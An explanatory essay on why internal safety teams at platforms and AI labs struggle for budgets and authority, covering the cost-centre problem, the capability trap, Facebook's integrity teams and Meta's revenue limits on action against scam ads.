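# Internal safety teams at AI labs: resources, access to data and the cost-centre problem

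## What safety teams do and why their budgets are hard to defend

A safety team is a group inside a company whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's products. Online platforms began to build such teams around the turn of the century, and AI companies followed. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, the field's industry body, estimates that more than 100,000 people worldwide now do this work for platforms, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). Meta reports 40,000 people in "safety and security". AI companies employ far fewer. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to the news log *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which drew on an account by board member Zico Kolter.

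Most people on safety teams bring in no traceable revenue. They compete for money and staff with colleagues who do, and they often lose.

### The teams and their daily work

Platforms use the term "trust and safety" for writing and enforcing rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, distinguishes this work from computer security by whether the attacker breaks the system. A hacker who manipulates a database to extract private records is a security problem, while someone who sends a hurtful message that the network stores and delivers as intended is a trust and safety problem. At Facebook, and later Meta, the product and engineering side of this work is called "integrity".

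The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists the quite different jobs that safety staff do day to day. Policy staff write the rules and brief executives on hard cases. Operations staff run the review queues and manage the moderators, many of whom work for outside vendors. Engineers build the software that catches violations automatically, and data scientists estimate how much still gets through. Investigators trace networks of abusive accounts, while another group responds to the police and handles emergencies.

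Responsible AI teams work on fairness, transparency and other social effects of AI systems. They might test whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

Only some of the safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble trust and safety teams. Anthropic's Safeguards team is one that does. It looks for misuse of the company's Claude models and builds defences against it, with staff from policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence (Anthropic, *Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). In a job advertisement, Anthropic says the team's engineers will monitor for unwanted behaviour, flag it to human analysts, and pass patterns of abuse to researchers who can make the models more resistant during training.

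Other groups at the labs do research that has no close counterpart at a platform. Alignment researchers study how to train models that act as their developers intend. Evaluators and "red teams" test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, ideally before anyone outside the lab can use it. Anthropic has an Alignment Science team and a Frontier Red Team. OpenAI assigned testing for catastrophic risks to a Preparedness team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up that team, which OpenAI denies.

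### What a safety team needs

All of these teams depend on staff, compute, time before launch, data access, and the authority to delay a product, and somebody else in the company usually controls all five.

Staff numbers matter most where the work is hard to automate, such as moderating slang, satire or posts in a small language. Eissfeldt, then safety head at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Mukherjee, then a research head at Google, observed in *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (2023) that a demand for more moderation may go unmet when it is specific to one country or language and the cost grows too large. Compute, the processor time needed to train, run and study AI models, is also scarce, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer or train the next model at the same time.

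As products ship faster, safety teams have less time to test them before launch, and a test that takes six weeks is of little use if the launch is four weeks away. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* quotes a memo that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, sent to staff when the company reorganised its safety teams in 2026. Chen wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly".

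Data access means what the company lets a safety team see, collect and keep, including user records, test results, unreleased models and incident reports. In a Stanford lecture, *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, Stamos (2026) compares fighting abuse without measurement to shooting in the dark. User complaints alone are a poor measure of abuse because many victims never complain. A team also needs to draw and label random samples, which it can do only if the company gives it access to the database.

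A safety team's authority depends on whom it reports to. Stamos, who was Facebook's chief security officer in 2017, and his colleagues write that product executives there chose the features and set the measures of success, while most safety teams sat under the chief operating officer alongside human resources and legal. So the people who found the harm had no say over product engineers' targets. This seems common. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals and heard repeatedly about heavy responsibility with limited autonomy.

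### A cost with no matching entry

Management accountants classify the parts of a company by what their managers are responsible for. The OpenStax textbook chapter *9.3 Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers* defines a cost centre as a unit whose manager is responsible only for costs, and a profit centre as one whose manager is responsible for both revenues and costs. It also describes discretionary cost centres, whose spending has no well-defined relationship to the company's products, and gives the example of a human resources department that requires safety training for everyone. Most AI safety teams fit the definition of a discretionary cost centre. People in the technology industry use "cost centre" more loosely, for any unit whose spending appears in the accounts but which gets no credit for revenue.

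In the chapter's invented example, a department store's cleaners overspend their December budget by $980 because heavy snow forces them to buy salt, mops and warning signs and to work overtime. The children's clothing department beats its profit target by $3,891 that month, partly because customers can get in safely. The managers happen to notice the connection and praise the cleaners, but the accounts show the cleaners' work only as an overspend, and neither department's report records the falls it prevented.

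Prevented harm produces no invoice, refund or lawsuit, and putting a value on it means estimating what would have happened otherwise. The costs of safety work are easy to see, though, and they go beyond salaries. According to Stamos, executives see safety staff as disabling advertisements, blocking accounts, slowing development and reducing engagement. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that colleagues often saw them as a cost centre or, worse, as blockers of new products.

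Safety teams produce numbers, such as user reports handled or violations caught, but these measure activity. A fall in violations caught might mean less abuse or a worse detector. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee add that users' trust changes slowly and that preventive work, which users never see, is hard to credit to anyone. They write that when money is tight, explaining how this work affects revenue or brand becomes a matter of survival.

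Even very rich companies ration resources. In the guest post *Rob's Notes 36*, Bellack, a former product manager who spent fifteen years at Google, could not recall a single team that came to a planning meeting without asking to grow. Executives cannot follow the details of every request, so they convert the requests into comparable targets. A product team can promise revenue, and a legal team can point to companies destroyed by scandal. Safety teams have no agreed standard of "safe enough" to aim at, and their warnings are hard to distinguish from other teams' urgent requests. This is one insider's account, though it fits what the interview studies found.

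### Why cutting prevention looks efficient

The problem is older than social media. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is a study of why companies neglect improvement and maintenance even when the work would pay for itself. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company.

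In their model, output equals the time people spend working multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Capability builds up after a delay when people spend time on improvement, and it declines when nobody maintains it.

When output falls short of the target, managers can demand more hours, which raises output immediately, but only while the overtime lasts. They can instead have people improve the process, which makes every later hour more productive. But that takes months for simple processes and sometimes years for complex ones, and it may fail. Most managers under pressure demand more hours. Once people have no spare hours left, they make time for the extra work by skipping maintenance, training and documentation.

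Moving hours from maintenance to production works at first, because capability takes time to decay. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period", in which a supervisor gets higher output and a lower maintenance bill. Then equipment starts to fail and output drops below target again. Managers respond with more pressure, which takes more time from prevention, and the loop repeats at a lower level of capability. Repenning and Sterman named this the capability trap. Getting out is unpleasant because moving time back to prevention lowers output before raising it.

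The feedback managers get from this misleads them. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more productive hours per worker each week. Under pressure, workers put in two extra hours and get the other four by quietly spending less time on improvement. The manager sees all six, attributes them to the pressure, and so overestimates its effect threefold. The resulting decline comes months or years later and looks like a new lapse by the staff. Meanwhile, the company promotes the people who rescue failing projects, since their work is visible.

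The draft of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* takes its fullest example from the chemicals company Du Pont. A maintenance department with a shrinking budget still has to repair what breaks, so it cuts planned maintenance. More things then break, and the remaining mechanics spend their time on repairs. By 1991 Du Pont was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, and its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Plants that had switched to prevention by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants were not randomly assigned to switch, so those that did may have had better managers to begin with.

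The argument applies to safety teams by a fairly close analogy. Clearing a queue of reported posts is repair, and redesigning the feature that generates the reports is maintenance. The analogy fails on who bears the loss. Du Pont's broken pumps stopped its own production, so the company eventually paid for its neglect. When a platform or an AI lab neglects prevention, users and strangers bear much of the loss, so the grace period can last as long as nobody makes the company pay.

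### A budget rule and an invented example

A company that counts only its own losses will spend on prevention up to the fall in the probability of an incident multiplied by what the incident would cost the company. If a safety team costs C per year, lowers the yearly chance of an incident from p₀ to p₁, and the company would lose L in an incident, the company funds the team only when

C ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × L.

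A hypothetical safety team costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. An incident would cost the company $200 million and people outside it $2 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Loss per incident | Expected yearly saving from the team |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $200 million | $12 million |
| Outsiders | $2 billion | $120 million |
| Everyone together | $2.2 billion | $132 million |

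The company would pay $20 million to save itself $12 million, so it refuses. Counting everyone, the refusal gives up $132 million in expected savings to avoid spending $20 million. No one here has miscalculated or acted maliciously. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and Bellack describes underinvestment in safety as a bet that society will keep absorbing them, as it did when manufacturers dumped chemicals into the Hudson River.

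The example favours the team because it assumes that everybody knows the two probabilities. In practice nobody does, and people can learn them only slowly from experience. The company's chance of going five years without an incident is 59% without the team (0.9^5) and 82% with it. An executive who closes the team will more often than not see five years without an incident and $100 million saved, and may conclude that the team had no effect.

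### How law enters the budget

Many trust and safety teams began partly as a way to comply with legislation, and some grew out of the legal department, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. That history encourages what can be called liability framing, in which companies treat safety as a question of what they may have to pay or admit in law rather than how much harm is done. Depending on the kind of law, this framing can enlarge or shrink a safety budget.

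Damages and fines for causing harm increase the company's loss L by the expected penalty, which is the chance of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty. In the invented example, the company would fund the team once an incident cost it about $333 million instead of $200 million, so a one-in-fifteen chance of having to compensate outsiders in full would be enough. For much of what users post, however, the expected penalty under American law is close to zero, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for other people's content. Penalties also have little effect on a firm too small to pay them.

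The law can also give a company a reason not to investigate harm. Under the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content if it removes the content quickly after becoming aware of it, so a company can avoid liability by not looking. Internal research carries a similar risk, because a study that finds a danger may later prove that the company knew about it. In March 2026, as Stamos recounts, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, and found that they knew their designs were dangerous. A lawyer who thinks only about liability might well advise against the study that a safety team most needs. Avoiding research doesn't remove the legal risk, however, because the jury also found negligence, which can cover dangers that a careful company would have discovered.

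A law can require companies to spend on safety whether or not anyone has been harmed. Britain's Online Safety Act partly works this way, and the regulator, Ofcom, fined one company, AVS Group, £1 million for missing age checks. The safety team can then justify its budget by showing what the law requires, without having to prove what it prevented. The risk is that companies will direct their spending to whatever the regulator inspects. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, reports a warning that companies that treat the work as compliance will favour problems they can measure over harder ones.

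The threat of new laws may matter too. A review in Tech Policy Press argues that social pressure and the threat of regulation did more than regulation itself to support many of the field's main achievements. Bellack similarly says that platforms are sensitive to bad press because executives fear it will create public demand for new rules.

### The claim that safety enables profit

Many people in the field reject the idea that their work only costs money. "It is a profit enabler," said one of twenty professionals interviewed by University of Washington researchers for a 2025 study that Jackson quotes. Another pointed out that Coca-Cola will not advertise beside a white supremacist post. They reason that users leave a service where strangers harass or cheat them, and that advertisers leave when their brands appear beside offensive content. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee likewise write that most platforms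 see long-term benefits in users' engagement and loyalty. In terms of the budget rule, this argument means that the company's own loss L is bigger than the finance department thinks, and that some of the benefit arrives every year, even without an incident.

I would expect this to hold for some harms and not others.

The claim is most plausible when advertisers and users object to the same things. According to Eissfeldt and Mukherjee, this is also when a platform has the strongest incentive to moderate. The claim is weaker for harm that advertisers never see, such as abuse in private messages, and weakest when the advertiser is committing fraud. Jackson doubts that the argument still persuades executives, because the largest platforms have grown more profitable while retreating from their safety commitments. Those profits are not conclusive, though, because, as Jackson acknowledges, investment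 in AI may be making up for business lost to the cuts.

Much of the evidence in favour is correlational. *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites a link between less exposure to harassment and more participation on gaming and social platforms. But friendly communities may have both for reasons other than safety work, and profitable companies can afford larger safety teams. A better test would give randomly chosen groups of users stronger protection and track their retention and spending for a year or more, since trust changes slowly. The groups would have to be whole communities where possible, because one user's protection affects another's experience. Advertisers buy space across a whole platform, so the effect on them needs a different test, such as comparing how their spending changes after a sudden safety cut with how it changes on similar platforms that made no cut. Twitter's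 cuts after October 2022 come closest to allowing this comparison, although its new owner changed much else at the same time.

Any such test should also measure the value of additional spending. Advertisers may well insist on some moderation, but a company could still conclude that a team half the size would satisfy them. To test that conclusion, a safety team would need abuse reports as well as retention and revenue records, which are usually held by the product and sales teams it competes with for money.

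## Facebook's integrity teams, 2016 to 2021

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) is a rare case in which outsiders have seen in detail how safety staff competed with the rest of a company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager on its civic integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents, which reached financial regulators, Congress and the press. Staff of the House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol later gathered more documents and interviewed employees.

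### Hiring after the 2016 election

American intelligence officials said that Russia had used Facebook to meddle in the 2016 presidential election, and the company drew heavy criticism in Washington. It created integrity teams in 2017 and placed them across the company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). Its safety and security workforce grew from 10,000 in 2016 to 40,000 by September 2021, and the company said it had spent more than $13 billion on the work since 2016, according to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021).

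Those totals cover much more than integrity teams. The 40,000 include outside contractors who moderate content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. They seem to include security staff too, because Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) lists the removal of covert influence operations and fake accounts among the results. It gives no breakdown. The civic integrity team, which handled elections, had only about 300 people, so the 40,000 figure is a poor guide to how many staff could change the product.

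The $13 billion is roughly $2.7 billion a year. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) puts the company's 2020 revenue at $86 billion, so the average year's safety spending was about 3% of that. The share for 2020 was probably higher, since the workforce was growing.

The spending had some effect. Facebook (2019) cited research from two American academic institutions, which found that engagement with false news had halved since 2016, and a similar finding by Le Monde for unreliable sites in France. Facebook chose which studies to cite but didn't conduct them. By 2021, it said it had moved safety staff into product development, after years of reacting to each abuse as it appeared. In Repenning and Sterman's terms, this was a move from repair to maintenance.

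### How a proposal won approval

Integrity teams could design fixes but usually couldn't launch them alone, because product executives set the goals. From January 2018 the main goal for the News Feed was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a score that gave one point for a like, five for a reaction and 30 for a significant comment. Executives also watched "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being, but Hagey and Horwitz found that comments and reshares had also been falling through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually leave.

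Integrity researchers had to report growth metrics in their own experiments. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the papers Haugen disclosed, is a plan to test three ways of slowing reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. The researchers would apply them to 3% of users for a month and compare those users with a control group of 1%. They would measure inflammatory posts and misinformation, as well as "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

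Even a fix with good results needed approval from Facebook's public policy team, which managed relations with governments. According to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft memo by the House committee's staff, the policy team reviewed changes for political and public relations risk and had final approval over the civic integrity team's work. The committee staff considered this unusual in the industry. They also concluded that fear of Republican reprisals did more than the pursuit of engagement to cause Facebook's failures before the Capitol attack.

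That conclusion limits what the cost-centre argument can explain, because a safety measure could fail without anyone calculating the revenue it would lose. One proposed tool would have told users that they had interacted with false news. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) cites two people who said policy executives vetoed the tool because it would mostly have notified people who shared right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, disputed this and said the tool had worked less well than hoped.

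### A ranking change and its price

Engagement clearly did determine the outcome in some cases, and the best documented one concerns reshares. The News Feed algorithm estimated how many people would comment on or share a post as it passed from one user to the next, and ranked the post higher when the estimate was high. Staff called this "downstream MSI". They had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, so the algorithm often promoted the material they were trying to contain.

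Facebook's ranking boosted posts that were predicted to draw comments and shares, using a factor called downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). In spring 2020 Facebook weakened this factor for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other posts. The extension mattered because the software that labelled posts as civic missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with MSI. Facebook kept the boost for most posts. In August 2021 it announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

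Hagey and Horwitz report the direction of these effects but not their size. Roose and colleagues, writing before Haugen's disclosures, do the same for an experiment that Facebook staff called "P(Bad for the World)". Staff surveyed users about which posts were bad for the world, trained an algorithm to predict the answers, and demoted the posts it predicted users would consider bad. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the bad content in people's feeds but did not reduce how often they opened Facebook, and Facebook approved it.

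The committee staff's memo does give the size of the effect for two other measures Facebook used around the 2020 election. One demoted posts from people who repeatedly shared misinformation. According to an internal update, it cut views of misinformation in civic groups by about 42%. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so part of the fall may have come from people seeing fewer group posts of any kind. Facebook switched the measure off in early December 2020, restored it after the Capitol attack, and switched it off again at the end of January.

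The other measure limited how many group invitations one person could send, to stop a few organisers from building huge groups within days. Facebook's assessment in February 2021 found that lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16 to 29%, the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5%, and daily active groups by 1 to 2%. The assessors had no comparable estimate of the harm prevented, only what they called "anecdotal evidence", such as the 400 people the limit had slowed on 4 November in the first "Stop the Steal" group, which disputed the election result. That month the Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all such limits on groups, and Facebook decided to keep the invitation cap for emergencies only.

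Short experiments may also overstate how much safety measures reduce engagement. Motyl and Ellingson, a former team leader at Facebook and Instagram, describe a longer test in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (2024). Meta researchers withheld protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of those users drifted away or quit, while the users with the strongest protections came to engage more. This is close to the randomised test of "safety enables profit" that the field needs, but the paper gives no figures. If they are right, a one-month experiment like the one in the reshare plan would record the loss of engagement and miss the later gain.

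Revenue can also rise when engagement falls. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off the ranking algorithm for 0.05% of users. Their engagement fell and they hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from them, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook kept its ranking anyway, so it was not simply maximising short-term revenue.

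### The cost of reviewing hate speech

Human review faced more ordinary budget pressure. In 2019 Facebook was spending over $2 million a week, or about $104 million a year, on reviewing possible hate speech. *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, by Aryan, Mukul and Singh, describes internal papers that set out a plan to cut the dollar cost of that review by 15% by the end of June. If the baseline was about $2 million a week, the cut would have saved about $300,000 a week. A full year of those savings would have equalled less than two hours of Facebook's 2020 revenue.

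A note of 6 August 2019, "Cost control: a hate speech exploration", looked for further cuts. According to the note, hate speech was the most expensive kind of content to review because it required speakers of local languages all over the world. Thalen, in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, reports that 74.9% of the spending went on reacting to content, mostly after users had complained, and the rest on content Facebook had found itself. The note proposed reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals, which in practice meant ignoring reports that looked "benign" and making appeals harder to file.

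There was a case for cutting review costs, because reviewers took action on at most 25% of the posts that users reported and so spent much of their time on posts that Facebook left up. Facebook denied that it had made any budget cuts and said that hours spent on hate speech had risen every year. It described the note as a search for efficiency, but the note's author wrote that the team needed to cut "a significant amount of our current capacity" to pay for new initiatives. According to Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Facebook also told the newspaper that the saved money had gone into improvements. Facebook's account and the author's could both be true if the total budget held steady while money moved from human review to other safety work. Facebook did not answer when Aryan and colleagues asked how its annual spending on hate-speech review had changed since 2019.

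How much harm the savings did depends on how well software could replace the reviewers. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that AI did more than 95% of the company's hate-speech removals. But in mid-2019 a senior engineer had estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of views of hate speech. Another team put the figure at 3 to 5% in March 2021, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which includes part of the Journal's report.

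Both figures can be true, because Zuckerberg's was a share of the posts that Facebook removed and the engineers' was a share of all the hate speech that people saw. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages with equal audiences, and Facebook removes 50 of them, 48 by software and two by hand. Software then accounts for 96% of the removals but has caught 4.8% of the hate speech. If human reviewers had removed ten messages instead of two, the software's share of removals would have been 83%. Cutting human review therefore makes the software look better without improving it, and the Journal reported that this happened to Facebook's public statistics.

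Facebook replied that removal is only part of the work. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the low estimates left out posts that Facebook demoted or that human reviewers took down, the Daily Maverick reported. This is a fair objection. According to an employee whom the committee staff quote, software accurate enough to delete posts automatically, meaning that 95% of the posts it flagged were hate speech, found about 1% of all hate speech. To find even 10%, it would have had to be wrong about more than three-quarters of the posts it flagged. Such errors matter less when posts are only demoted, and the employee thought demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech. Facebook said that its technology had halved the prevalence of hate speech, according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. The company declined to say what percentage of hate speech it demoted.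 Zuckerberg had at first limited how strongly the software could demote suspect posts because he was concerned about MSI, and later allowed full strength as an emergency measure.

### The end of the civic integrity team

For the 2020 election, the civic integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, prepared 63 of these emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" measures. Together, the measures cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%, according to a re-analysis cited in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

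On 2 December 2020 Rosen announced that Facebook would split up the civic integrity team. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (2020) reported that its members would join Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen. Facebook said the change would make integrity work more efficient and bring the team's lessons to the rest of the organisation. This was plausible on its face, since the engineers who own a product can ignore the problems a specialist team finds. The team also had poor relations with several others, including the one that ran the News Feed. In a performance review Rosen told Chakrabarti to have "zero drama" when working with other teams, which Chakrabarti took as a warning against dissent.

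Haugen told the committee staff that the break-up had weakened integrity work at a critical moment. In the same weeks, Facebook was withdrawing at least 34 of its 63 emergency measures while Stop the Steal groups were multiplying. By the end of November, staff had reviewed 321 such groups and Facebook had acted against 43.

After the election, Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the flood of posts attacking the result. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Chakrabarti accused Rosen of putting public relations risk ahead of social harm. A refusal like this limits a safety team's access to data before there are any findings to debate.

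It is hard to say how much the break-up mattered. Chakrabarti already worked under Rosen, so having a separate team had not given him the power to start the study. Facebook also had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so moderators had to wait for groups to break other rules. The company had some reason to relax, because its metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Rosen wrote that the temporary measures were only a small part of the company's strategy. The argument over whether safety teams should be separate or dispersed has since returned at OpenAI.

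### Did budgets follow scandal?

The timing of events at Facebook only partly fits the pattern critics often describe, in which companies pay for safety after a scandal and cut it when attention moves on.

| Date | Public pressure | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Russian interference in the US election | Created integrity teams and began a large expansion |
| First half of 2019 | Press exposé of moderators' working conditions | Planned to cut hate-speech review costs by 15% |
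| Summer and autumn 2020 | Fear of a disputed election | Built emergency measures while planning to reorganise the team behind them |
| December 2020 | Relief that the vote had gone smoothly | Dispersed the team and withdrew many measures |
| January 2021 | Attack on the Capitol | Restored many measures, then withdrew several again by April |
| September 2021 | First reports from Haugen's papers | Published its safety spending total |

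The emergency measures followed events most closely, sometimes to the day. They were also easy to switch on and off, whereas hiring and reorganising take months. The 2019 savings came while Facebook was getting bad press, and executives were already discussing the break-up in the summer of 2020, when worry about the election was high. Comparing the 2016 and 2021 workforces can't show which scandal, if any, prompted a particular round of hiring. Facebook was also growing, and a larger platform needs more moderators regardless of public criticism.

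Later cuts fit the claim better. According to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, the New York Times reported in 2022 that about 60 people at Meta focused mainly on elections, compared with an election team of more than 300 in 2020. Meta also closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. But public pressure is not always for more safety work. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton suggests that spending on moderation peaked between Donald Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency, and says conservative political pressure did much to end that era.

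### Meta's objection to the leaked papers

Facebook responded to the first reports by saying that its critics often left out "important context" and accusing the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations", according to APH Networks' *Facebook says it's invested over $13 billion in safety and security*. It also called some of the papers outdated. Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, denied that the company had ever put engagement before safety.

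Haugen copied only a small part of what Facebook's employees wrote, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes only some of what she copied. Employees also write more about their rejected proposals than about those that pass without opposition. So the papers can show that Zuckerberg or the policy staff blocked particular measures, but not how often this happened.

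The objection is weaker against the individual cases. The House committee's staff used interviews and briefings from Meta as well as documents, and they found the same conflicts over growth and politics. Facebook seldom questioned whether the papers were genuine and mostly disputed their interpretation. A list of every integrity proposal from these years, with test results and final decisions, would show whether the blocked ones were typical, but only Meta could compile it.

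## Meta's limits on action against scam advertising

Scam advertisers pay Meta, so removing one costs the company revenue that its finance staff can measure. In November and December 2025, Reuters published several stories about how Meta weighed that revenue, based on four years of internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The stories show Meta weighing the cost of safety work against the fines it expected. They won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted them under the title *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

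Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. In Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Newton reports that Meta also told him fraud made up less than 10% of revenue. That could be true even if the original estimate was right, because the 10.1% included illegal gambling and banned goods as well as fraud.

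In a narrower estimate, Meta's staff calculated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

### How Meta treats a suspected scammer

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram bid in automated auctions. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. A likely scammer who scores lower can keep advertising but has to pay more to win an auction. Meta developed this surcharge in 2024 and calls it a "penalty bid".

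There is a good reason for some caution. If the software gives 100 advertisers an 80% probability each, and its probabilities are accurate, banning them all would remove 80 scammers and 20 honest businesses. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let H be the harm from leaving a scammer in place and B the harm from banning an honest advertiser. At fraud probability p, a ban does less harm on average when

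p × H > (1 − p) × B,

so the break-even point is p = B / (B + H). A 95% threshold is right only if B is 19 times H. That is hard to defend when a single scam can take a victim's savings, unless the company is counting mainly its own losses. Penalty bids make the ratio less stark, because they reduce the harm done by the scammers who stay.

Suspected scammers have to bid more, so they lose more auctions and fewer users see their ads, while Meta earns more from each ad that still runs. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. If so, Meta did not profit from the surcharge overall. But scammers who earn enough from their victims can still afford the higher price. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against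 deceptive practices. Meta kept the company as a customer at higher prices before later cutting ties.

Meta also tolerated more violations from big customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads, so even an honest one will collect more strikes by mistake. A limit on the share of ads that break the rules would allow for this without giving large accounts hundreds of strikes.

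### Layoffs, compute and ignored reports

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, and one internal document from that year mentions a "lack of investment" in automated detection. Managers told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue.

According to a planning document for the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team handling advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. The document also said Meta was putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of it and merely "keep the lights on". Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said Meta had substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads in recent years. Both accounts can be true, because the document describes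 one low point and Stone was speaking in late 2025.

Safety staff estimated that by 2023 users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about messages from fraudsters, rather than ads, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

Meta would have had to change its rules, not just add reviewers, to remove some scams. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

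Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell 58% in the 18 months before November 2025. It also removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. Platformer questions how much the fall in reports shows, given that Meta had failed to act on so many valid ones. Users who get no response may well stop reporting. Newton also notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but removal counts depend on how many scammers try to advertise, so they don't show which company does better. The share of fraudulent ads in a random sample would be a better measure, but Newton points out that no platform publishes that figure.

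### The revenue guardrail

A revenue guardrail is an internal limit on how much income a safety measure may cost the company. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit came to about $135 million. Revenue lost when the team mistakenly blocked honest ads counted towards the limit, and the manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious."

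Another document, from November 2024, put Meta's revenue from scam ads that "present higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. If that rate held into 2025, the guardrail was about 4% of the six-month figure, or one week of that revenue.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's note refers to "specific revenue guardrails", which sounds like more than a forecast, but Meta's conduct partly supports Stone's account. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together brought in $67 million a month, which would be $402 million over six months, three times the guardrail. Either the limit was flexible or other ads replaced most of the lost revenue.

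When Meta bans an advertiser, the next-highest bidder takes the space and usually pays somewhat less. If replacement ads recovered 80% of the revenue, the team could remove $675 million of scam ads before the net loss reached $135 million. That is 19% of the higher-risk total, compared with 4% if no revenue were recovered. The actual recovery rate is probably in Meta's auction records, and without it nobody outside the company can tell how much the guardrail restricted the team.

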